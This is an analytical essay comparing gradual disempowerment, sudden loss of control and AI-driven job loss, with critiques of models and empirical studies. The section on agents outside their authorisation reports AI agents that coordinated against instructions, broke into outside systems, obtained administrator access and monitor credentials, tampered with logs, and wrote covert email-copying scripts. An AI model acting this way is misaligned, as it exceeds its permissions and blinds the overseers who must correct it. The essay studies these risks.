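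Whether small losses of oversight add up to a permanent one depends heavily on whether the failures are linked. Suppose three forums each have a 10% chance of failing in some decade. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If they always fail together from a single cause, it is 10%, a hundred times higher. The Dutch scandal is some evidence that such failures can be linked, because several forums went along with the same harsh rule. It is weaker evidence about AI, which played a small part, and the loss was not permanent, because the forums recovered.

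### From accumulated damage to collapse

Kasirzadeh describes more exactly how failures might spread. Drawing on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce results that none would produce alone, she divides a catastrophe into four stages. It begins with a disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads to connected systems, such as those that rely on that model's output. Next it grows, either because each system builds on the previous one's errors or because the effects return to their source and repeat. Finally, the whole network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

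She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. In one of her feedback loops, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. In her 2040 thought experiment, governments consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but companies resist the taxes that would fund it, so the economic damage remains and worsens the political damage. Her account allows for partial recoveries, as long as the general trend is towards fragility.

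Kasirzadeh's path ends in blackouts and war. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future that requires no such breakdown, in which the electricity could stay on and elections could continue while human decisions mattered less and less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two. It defines gradual loss of control as accumulated damage followed by a critical event, but its worked example leads from widespread AI use, through lost jobs, to people who cannot afford to survive, with no critical event. A trigger can only be dangerous to a society that is already fragile, so on Kasirzadeh's account, warning signs could appear in power grids and markets as well as in parliaments.

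One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

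The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it encourages detailed monitoring and more realistic simulations. She is right that a simple model can leave out important factors. But people monitoring these harms need to know what level should alarm them, and she leaves the threshold values to other work. Until someone sets those values, almost any series of bad events could fit the accumulative hypothesis.

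### Whether the public would accept it

Jedlička's main criticism of Kasirzadeh, and of Kulveit and colleagues, is that their accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects resistance to grow because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. He also cites reactance, the psychological tendency to fight for a freedom that seems threatened.

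He takes this further with the idea of a "social singularity". In futurist writing, the technological singularity is the point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human understanding. A social singularity would be a break in society that people cause because they expect that moment, whether or not it comes. If warnings about disempowerment led to strikes, bans or new laws, those responses could prevent the disempowerment.

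The replies to this are fairly strong. Jedlička himself says that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes work by withdrawing labour, so if the first two premises are right, strikes would lose their force just when people most needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to contain a revolt. The public may not be united, either. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the technology, and other people may grow attached to AI companions and defend them.

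He concedes that his historical cases are analogies, and that past escapes from dangerous technology do not guarantee another. His paper makes it look improbable that oversight would erode smoothly and without opposition, but it does not estimate how likely an effective backlash is. He also points out that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, so the prospect of conflict is only partly reassuring.

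### A model of institutional capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to date the loss of oversight in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of thinking. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower problems. Sahoo expects AI-run information systems to strengthen this habit by promoting whatever holds attention. Officials would then have to react quickly, and human deliberation would look too slow, so they would delegate more to AI. Their best analysts would move to emergency work or leave, and after some years nobody would remain who could challenge the AI's recommendations.

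The model follows capacity, C, an institution's ability to contest and change those recommendations, from one year to the next:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD − α if capacity is unused)

Here D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, δ is the yearly loss from delegating everything, and α is the further loss when staff don't use their skills. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and whose staff don't use their skills therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. After ten years it has 0.83¹⁰, or about 0.16, of its original capacity. In the welfare ministry, twenty reviewers would have become about as effective as three. An institution that delegates half its decisions and whose staff keep using their skills loses 4% a year, and still has 0.66 of its capacity after ten years.

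In a second equation, delegation rises as crises attract more attention and as capacity falls. Together, the equations are supposed to produce a point of no return, below which rebuilding capacity would take more resources than any institution would choose to commit.

In Sahoo's simulations, an institution without safeguards reaches this point after 18 years, give or take three. Registers in which people can challenge decisions, and rules that reserve some attention for high-impact problems, delay it to about 25 years. Separate prevention budgets that cannot be spent on crises delay it to about 38. The institution recovers only with a package that also requires human deliberation on major decisions, creates public forums to debate values, and limits how far trouble in one area can spread to others. Sahoo adds that a register could do harm, because a visible but useless right to object may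 make people more willing to accept further delegation. That fits the experience of Robodebt debtors, who could formally appeal to a tribunal whose rulings the department ignored.

### Testing the model

The equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so capacity falls in every year in which an institution delegates anything. It holds steady only if the institution delegates nothing and uses all its capacity all the time. In one of the two possible long-run outcomes Sahoo describes, an institution has enough capacity to keep delegation in check, but even that institution would decline under the equation as printed. The equation also could not produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the full package of safeguards, so the simulation must contain something that the paper does not state.

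Real institutions hire, train and reorganise. If they rebuild 5% of their capacity a year, the results change considerably.

| Case | Yearly loss in the model | Capacity after 10 years | With 5% yearly rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation, capacity idle | 17% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full delegation, capacity in use | 8% | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Half delegation, capacity in use | 4% | 0.66 | 1.10 |

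The third institution now grows by 1% a year instead of shrinking. The first still loses most of its capacity, so rebuilding does not remove the worry. The 5% is also an assumption, and an office under pressure to save money may rebuild nothing. But decline in the model now depends on whether capacity is lost faster than it is rebuilt, and Sahoo estimates only one of those rates.

The dates are hard to check because the paper gives no number for the point of no return and no exact formula for delegation. After 18 years without rebuilding, the institution in the first row would have 3.5% of its capacity left and the one in the third row would have 48%, and either figure could be the threshold. When Sahoo varied the two rates, the point of no return came after 8 to 12 years with high rates and 40 to 50 years with low ones. All these runs ended the same way, which isn't surprising because capacity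 can only decline in the model, but Sahoo treats this as a sign that the conclusion is robust.

The sources for the two rates give them little support. For the claim that complex skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice, Sahoo cites a 2009 article titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". A source for losses when staff change roles is titled "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity", and another, on the effects of turnover, has a title about whether diverse management teams help or hinder foreign expansion. These titles suggest work on quite different questions, though titles can mislead.

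The units are also wrong. One of the figures behind δ is a monthly loss of 10–15% in people's ability to correct AI decisions, which Sahoo converts into a yearly loss of 10–15%. Compounded over twelve months, it would be 72–86%. Other figures are losses per task cycle or per change of role, which cannot be converted into yearly rates without knowing how often those cycles or changes happen. Correcting some of these mistakes would give a faster rate of erosion, so they do not show that the real rate is below 8% a year.

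As a historical check, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper also says that prevention fell from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. If $150 billion were 86% of the total, the federal budget would have been about $174 billion, but it was more than $2 trillion. Perhaps the percentages refer only to prevention and crisis spending combined. Even then, the figures measure money rather than skill, and they come almost entirely from years when AI made few government decisions.

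Sahoo acknowledges several of these limits, including the uncertain rates, the single-country case and the assumption that institutions change smoothly. The model is still useful for stating the hypothesis precisely, but its figures of 18, 25 and 38 years should not be treated as forecasts. In the model, giving idle staff regular practice preserves nine percentage points of capacity a year, while halving full delegation preserves four. The welfare ministry could test the effect of practice by having some reviewers decide some cases from scratch each week and comparing their skills with those of colleagues who only approve.

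### When a loss becomes permanent

The fifth premise therefore rests on very little measurement. Sahoo's argument for it is that once an institution has lost most of its expertise, rebuilding would take years of spending with nothing to show at first, while the AI system already works and costs less. That could well stop a single ministry from rebuilding. But countries have rebuilt far more when they had to, as West Germany and Japan did with their governments after 1945. They had outside help, which would not be available if every country had lost the same capacity.

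Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be global. Jedlička doubts this because the United States, China and the European Union have different laws, economies and political systems, and already govern AI differently. A country that had kept its expertise could show others how to recover theirs. The cautious country might still fall behind its competitors and have to follow them, but that again depends on how much of a disadvantage caution is.

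*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Sahoo on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the model but questions its starting assumption that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. It suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. If so, AI would be speeding up an old process, and studies of recent automation would miss much of it. But people have reformed many institutions that served them badly, which is a reason to doubt that such losses are usually permanent.

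Some loss of influence may also be acceptable. Most people have no say in how a central bank sets interest rates or how a pilot lands a plane, and few of them mind. If an AI-run benefits office paid the right amount on the right day, many claimants would gladly give up their influence over how it worked. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that people benefit from such an arrangement only while it suits the institution. Human life needs land, energy and food, and a system that no longer depended on people might put them to other uses, so they think disempowerment could end in extinction. Sahoo adds that people's values change, so a system built around the values of 2026 might govern people in 2050 who no longer share them. In both cases, the important question is whether people could still take the power back, as an airline can by dismissing a pilot.

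Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is and how it relates to AI alignment, according to 80,000 Hours, which labels its own profile of the problem "exploratory". The evidence supports taking the first four premises seriously as a description of pressures on institutions, but it does not yet justify much confidence in the fifth, or a date for it.

"Gradual" may also be misleading. Jedlička thinks the forces he describes could act over years or decades, and that a long, quiet drift could end in a sudden revolt. In Kasirzadeh's story, rapid automation begins in the late 2020s and the collapse comes in 2040. That is slow compared with a cyberattack, but about as long as Australia will have taken to remedy Robodebt.

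## The case for putting sudden loss of control first

The main reason for putting sudden loss of control first is that it might leave nobody able to repair the damage. Australia could remedy Robodebt, though slowly, because its courts still worked and its records still existed when the government conceded. The argument is that AI may soon surpass people in most cognitive work, possibly faster than institutions can respond. Powerful systems may not act as their developers intend, and the resulting loss of control could be permanent. On this view, governments and companies must prepare in advance because they may have no chance to do so afterwards.

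### Urgency and importance

Two of these premises are reasons to act soon, and the other two are reasons to care a great deal about the outcome, whenever it comes.

| Premise | What it supports | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may soon surpass people in most cognitive work | Urgency | Bottlenecks in AI research |
| The change could outpace institutions | Urgency | Slow adoption, or emergency plans that are already in place |
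| Powerful systems may not act as intended | Importance | Reliable ways to align or contain them |
| Failure could be permanent | Importance | Institutions that survive and can rebuild |

Preparation for a permanent disaster has to come before the event, but when it must begin depends on how soon the disaster could happen and how long preparation takes. A permanent disaster that could not happen before 2090 would matter enormously, but a government that needed ten years to prepare could start in 2080. A fault that will stop card payments for an hour next Tuesday is urgent, even though it hardly matters.

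The latest year to start preparing for a sudden loss of control is the earliest plausible date of the event minus the time preparation takes. If the safeguards take five years to build and the event could come in three, the work should have started two years ago. But even a short timeline would justify little spending today if a ministry could buy the safeguards in a month. The case for urgency therefore depends on how slowly institutions move as well as how fast AI improves.

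### How AI research could speed itself up

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the most prominent recent case for urgency. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of progress into months or less. AI systems would do research that produces better AI systems, which would then do more and better research. The paper focuses on software because a company can use an improved system for further research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

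Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match human experts at roughly today's running costs, a single company's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. After full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by as much.

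Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so adding more researchers brings less than proportional progress. Economists use a number called r, the returns to research effort, to compare growth in the research workforce with the rising difficulty of discoveries. If r is below 1, the difficulty rises faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

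Chan and colleagues describe several possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, though systems can also learn from their own attempts in fields such as mathematics, where answers are quick to check. A single training run can take three months or more. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation. The paper makes a good case that an explosion is possible, but gives much weaker support for expecting one.

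Speed could cause problems even if every AI system followed its instructions. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an earlier paper on the same possibility, likewise treats an AI takeover as one of many challenges that would arrive together if decades of science took only years or months.

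### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this feedback is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in staff or computing power. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing to reach a given level of ability, and let C be the AI's capability. In their baseline model the acceleration sustains itself when

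ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Ȧ is the rate at which algorithms improve. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity that follows from a 1% change in the second. The first term is the effect of past discoveries on later ones. The product is the effect of the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make the AI more capable and a more capable AI improves algorithms faster. Suppose, for illustration, that the first term is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. The loop then sustains itself only if a 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by more than 1.2%.

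Cunningham and colleagues measure the capability of real systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a common scale. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on AI engineers' reports of their own gains, they estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents came into use. On this estimate the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future. They call the calculation rough, and people don't always judge accurately how much a tool has helped them.

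The 9% is compatible with the estimates of r above 1, because those estimates concern what would happen once AI did all the research, while the 9% describes companies in which people still do much of it. Chan and colleagues agree that current productivity gains fall short of the threshold. Progress can also accelerate without being self-sustaining, as long as companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people.

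An acceleration might also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%, and making it free would cut it by half. Further progress would then depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes far better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at most of the work the wider economy pays for.

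Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit that he thinks recent models have neglected. Growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the time needed for each round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If one generation of AI took twelve months to build, the next six, the next three, and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. If none could take less than three months, only four would fit. The argument for urgency doesn't require infinite growth, because four large jumps in capability within two years would still be too many for a government that needs four years to pass a law and put it into practice.

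### Agents outside their authorisation

Until recently, the premise that powerful AI systems may not act as intended rested mainly on theory and laboratory demonstrations. In July 2026 OpenAI was running computer security tests on about 1,200 AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work, gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them pass. Some tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

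*Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, says Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. It also describes an earlier phase, in which agents obtained administrator access during a training run and the company noticed only when they crashed a server. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. Most of the cases that followed were milder. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

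These incidents are good evidence that capable systems sometimes go well beyond their instructions and that their developers can be slow to notice. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control much as the European Union does. Under either definition, OpenAI arguably lost control of some of its agents for several days. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it did, and warns that the same could happen in financial markets.

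The incidents are poor evidence that a loss of control would be permanent, because OpenAI regained control and Hugging Face rebuilt its systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) insists that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of people's attempts to stop it and the loss of any realistic means of recovery are separate steps that each need their own evidence. The July incidents were a clear example of an initial failure and a limited example of its spread. Attempts to stop the agents came late, but they worked.

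OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the incident shows more about AI companies than about the products customers use. These companies will have to keep testing stronger models in the same way.

### The evidence that moved Amodei and Christiano

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, names the evidence that changed his mind about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, and he judged that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer. Second, the July incident made him worry that within 6 to 12 months an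 equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

That window runs from March to September 2027, so people will soon be able to check the worry against events. Amodei gives no calculation to support it. The damage he describes would be huge but probably repairable, so this is more an argument that the risk is urgent than that the harm would be permanent. He does expect the possible damage to grow as AI becomes more powerful, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

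In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, Amodei says the probability of an AI disaster isn't fixed but depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If he is right, those choices also partly determine how much time there is to prepare. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

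*The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a column in The Indian Express, points out that Amodei sells the technology he wants to slow and that the rules he proposes would affect his competitors. It concludes that such warnings should inform policy but not determine it. The evidence for the July incident doesn't depend on Amodei's word, however. Investigators from two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident separately from OpenAI, although The New Indian Express reports that they had six days on site and no access to the model.

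Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to work on reducing that risk. His warning counts for more than the same words from someone who had always expected the worst. But none of the year's incidents demonstrated an irreversible loss of control, and Amodei's two reasons are easier to check than Christiano's judgement.

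### Whether slow adoption protects people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the leading case against a sudden transformation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. They argue that inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A better model has little effect on the economy until someone builds a useful product from it and organisations change how they work. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, for example, but most of the gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories.

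On this view, the large economic and social effects of AI will take decades, and institutions will have time to adapt. People and organisations will stay in charge, and more and more of their work will consist of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast-takeoff scenarios and think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They also warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be normal, for instance by worsening inequality. They present this as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it.

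Their point about adoption is strong when applied to the welfare ministry. A model that could decide every benefit claim tomorrow would still need a contract, a link to old databases, staff who can use it and perhaps a new law. Chan and colleagues similarly concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe would also leave most of the economy changing at its usual pace.

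The results of 2026 make the argument that slow adoption offers protection harder to defend for AI companies, which don't have to wait for customers because they use their own products. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This adoption took sixteen months, in the one industry whose output is better AI. Slow adoption also offers little protection against harm that begins before release. No customer had bought the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and nobody had decided to deploy them outside OpenAI.

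*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) is Narayanan and Kapoor's response to the incidents. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI would require no drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. They now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that controlling more capable agents will require adequate investment in control methods. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Their emphasis has noticeably changed, but they have not adopted the opposing view. They maintain that known control methods would have prevented the July incident, and are cautiously optimistic that such methods can keep up as agents become more capable.

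The claim that most of the economy will change slowly still stands. The more important claim for this comparison is that slow economic change gives society time to prepare for a failure inside an AI company, and that is less clear.

### Whether unreliable systems could take over

Another reason to doubt a takeover is that AI systems make mistakes. Suppose a plan to escape human control takes 500 steps, an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan. The plan would succeed about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). The same 1% error rate produces the welfare ministry's 100 wrong decisions a day. Unreliability therefore makes a takeover less likely, because it needs a long run of successes, but makes gradual harm more likely, because that needs only frequent small failures that nobody corrects.

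AI systems are still often unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that current systems misrepresent their own work and cannot complete some tasks, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

But the calculation assumes a single attempt in which no mistake can be corrected. Agents can often notice an error and try again, and many can run at once. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be more than 99.9%. Real attempts would not be independent, because agents that share a model share its weaknesses, and a clumsy failure should alert the people in charge if anyone is watching. But in OpenAI's training run, the agents had administrator access before anybody noticed them.

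The word "unreliable" also covers both failing at a task and ignoring instructions. The first fault makes a system less dangerous if it rebels, but the second makes loss of control more likely. The July agents had both faults. They failed many of their tests but did some other things very well. The argument from unreliability therefore holds for systems too incompetent to carry out long plans, but it weakens as competence improves faster than obedience.

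### Whether strong oversight would let society survive

If an abrupt failure would destroy everything regardless of what institutions did beforehand, spending on ordinary oversight could not reduce that risk. Work on the slow and sudden risks would then compete for every post and grant. If good oversight could stop such a failure early or help people recover from it, some of the same spending would reduce both risks.

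The July failure offers some encouragement because it developed over days and weeks, and a person with access to the logs and the authority to stop the run could have ended it. The missing safeguards were fairly ordinary. The New Indian Express reports that the agents were not monitored during the evaluation, and that the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly now gets five days to test models before release, down from five weeks. Automation can produce the same weaknesses in a benefits office.

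A more capable system might leave less time to respond or interfere with the monitoring. In a later phase of the July incident, agents obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor them. Chan and colleagues also expect the checks between companies, states and branches of government to work only as long as nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Courts, for example, could do little to restrain a system or group able to ignore their orders.

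Sienicki and Sienicki separate the capacity to prevent a failure from the capacity to recover, but point out that the same institutions may provide both. A country with trustworthy records, working courts and people who can run a payment system by hand would probably recover from a botnet that disabled much of the internet. None of these would help after human extinction. How much oversight helps therefore depends on the mix of failures. If eight in ten possible abrupt failures developed slowly enough for overseers to catch, and good overseers stopped half of those, they would remove 40% of the risk. If only two in ten developed that slowly, the overseers would remove 10%. All the evidence from 2026 comes from the slower kind, because nobody has observed a failure too fast for overseers to catch.

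An evaluator who works inside an AI company, can read what its systems did and has the power to stop them would reduce the risks of both sudden loss of control and eroding accountability. A sudden loss of control would most likely begin inside these companies, and accountability could erode there too. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in it. Reviewers in public software projects are leaving fewer comments per line of code, which may be an early sign of this.

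Much of the other spending does not overlap in this way. The welfare ministry's twenty case reviewers could not have seen what was happening on OpenAI's servers, and an evaluator at OpenAI cannot cancel a wrongful debt.

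## Where a sudden loss of jobs fits

AI could cause mass unemployment even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, because employers could replace staff faster than those people found other work. Governments know this kind of harm from past recessions, so they already have statistics that would reveal it and programmes meant to soften it.

### Displacement against rehiring

Suppose AI eliminates 3 million jobs in a country with a workforce of 30 million, and up to 40,000 displaced workers a month can find new jobs. Whether the country goes through a shock or an adjustment depends on how quickly the old jobs disappear.

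| | Over ten years | Over eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each month | 25,000 | about 167,000 |
| Possible new placements each month | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Displaced workers without a job at the end | almost none | about 2.3 million |
| Further time needed to place them | none | 57 months |

In the slow case, jobs are never lost faster than people are rehired. In the fast case, only 720,000 of the 3 million find work within the eighteen months. The other 2.28 million, 7.6% of the workforce, join those who were already unemployed. A backlog builds up whenever the 3 million jobs are lost in less than 75 months.

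The rehiring rate could change. People who lose their wages spend less, so shops and restaurants hire fewer staff, and AI may take over the jobs for which displaced workers are retraining. But cheaper production could create demand for work that people still do. If placements doubled to 80,000 a month, 1.56 million people would still have no job after eighteen months, but the backlog would clear in another 20 months instead of 57. The subtitle of *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) states that job losses show up before job creation. If so, rehiring would be slowest early on, when the most people were out of work.

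Public support has to last as long as the backlog. At £1,500 a month per person, the fast case would cost £3.4 billion a month at its peak and about £128 billion by the time the last person found work. Most American states stop regular unemployment benefits after 26 weeks, and if employers hired people in the order they lost their jobs, anyone displaced after the second month would wait longer than that. Even in November 2026, with unemployment at only 4%, about 1.9 million Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026).

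Officers also have to process the claims. If each claim takes two hours and an officer works 140 hours a month, the slow case requires about 360 officers and the fast one about 2,400. A welfare ministry that could not train that many in time would be tempted to let software decide the claims and to drop the reviews. A sudden loss of jobs could therefore speed up the erosion of accountability.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

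*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, at 89% of its starting level instead of 110%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be dismissed. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use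 AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it began before ChatGPT, and their sample contains only firms that survived the whole period. In their regressions, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9.1 points once they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Education may be a separate explanation, or it may be how AI has its effect, because AI is good at the written-down knowledge that degrees teach. Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper (Tucker 2026), reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, again mainly through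 fewer hires.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. New staff are harder to supervise and train from a distance, so firms that work remotely may prefer experienced people. Remote work and AI also affect largely the same occupations. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They put the correlation between the two kinds of exposure at 0.77. High exposure to either one alone predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

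Other evidence also suggests that factors besides AI have hurt young workers. Economists at the New York Fed calculate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Temple University (2026) reports a study by Joshua Mask in which new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, while exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect.

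But remote work does not remove the gap in the payroll data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. The two teams measured different outcomes, one the junior share of hires up to 2025 and the other the number of young people employed up to mid-2026. Both studies are consistent with remote work having started the decline and AI making it worse, but neither demonstrates this.

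In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment instead. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Summer matters because this group's unemployment rate is then nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. According to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, the average rate in the earlier summers ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%. Fairlie and Wu found no spike in 2026 and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result. They did find some evidence of a link with remote work.

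These findings are compatible with the 19% shortfall. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer but now manages a shop counts as a loss to exposed occupations, but she still has a job. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, and total employment in that age group fell by only 1.9%. So far this looks like an adjustment, though it may leave graduates like her worse off.

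### Official figures and a break in the trend

The latest American figures show weak hiring but no collapse. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs that month, and that revisions cut 78,000 jobs from the figures for the previous two months. Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, from 4.5% a year earlier. This seems to be mainly because the labour force shrank, by about 1.04 million people over the year according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so the number in work hardly changed.

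Employment by industry shows no clear sign of AI's effects either. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports little change that month in information or professional services, two sectors with many jobs exposed to AI. Finance had lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, but the figures do not show why. AI also creates some work. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes part of this growth to data centre construction.

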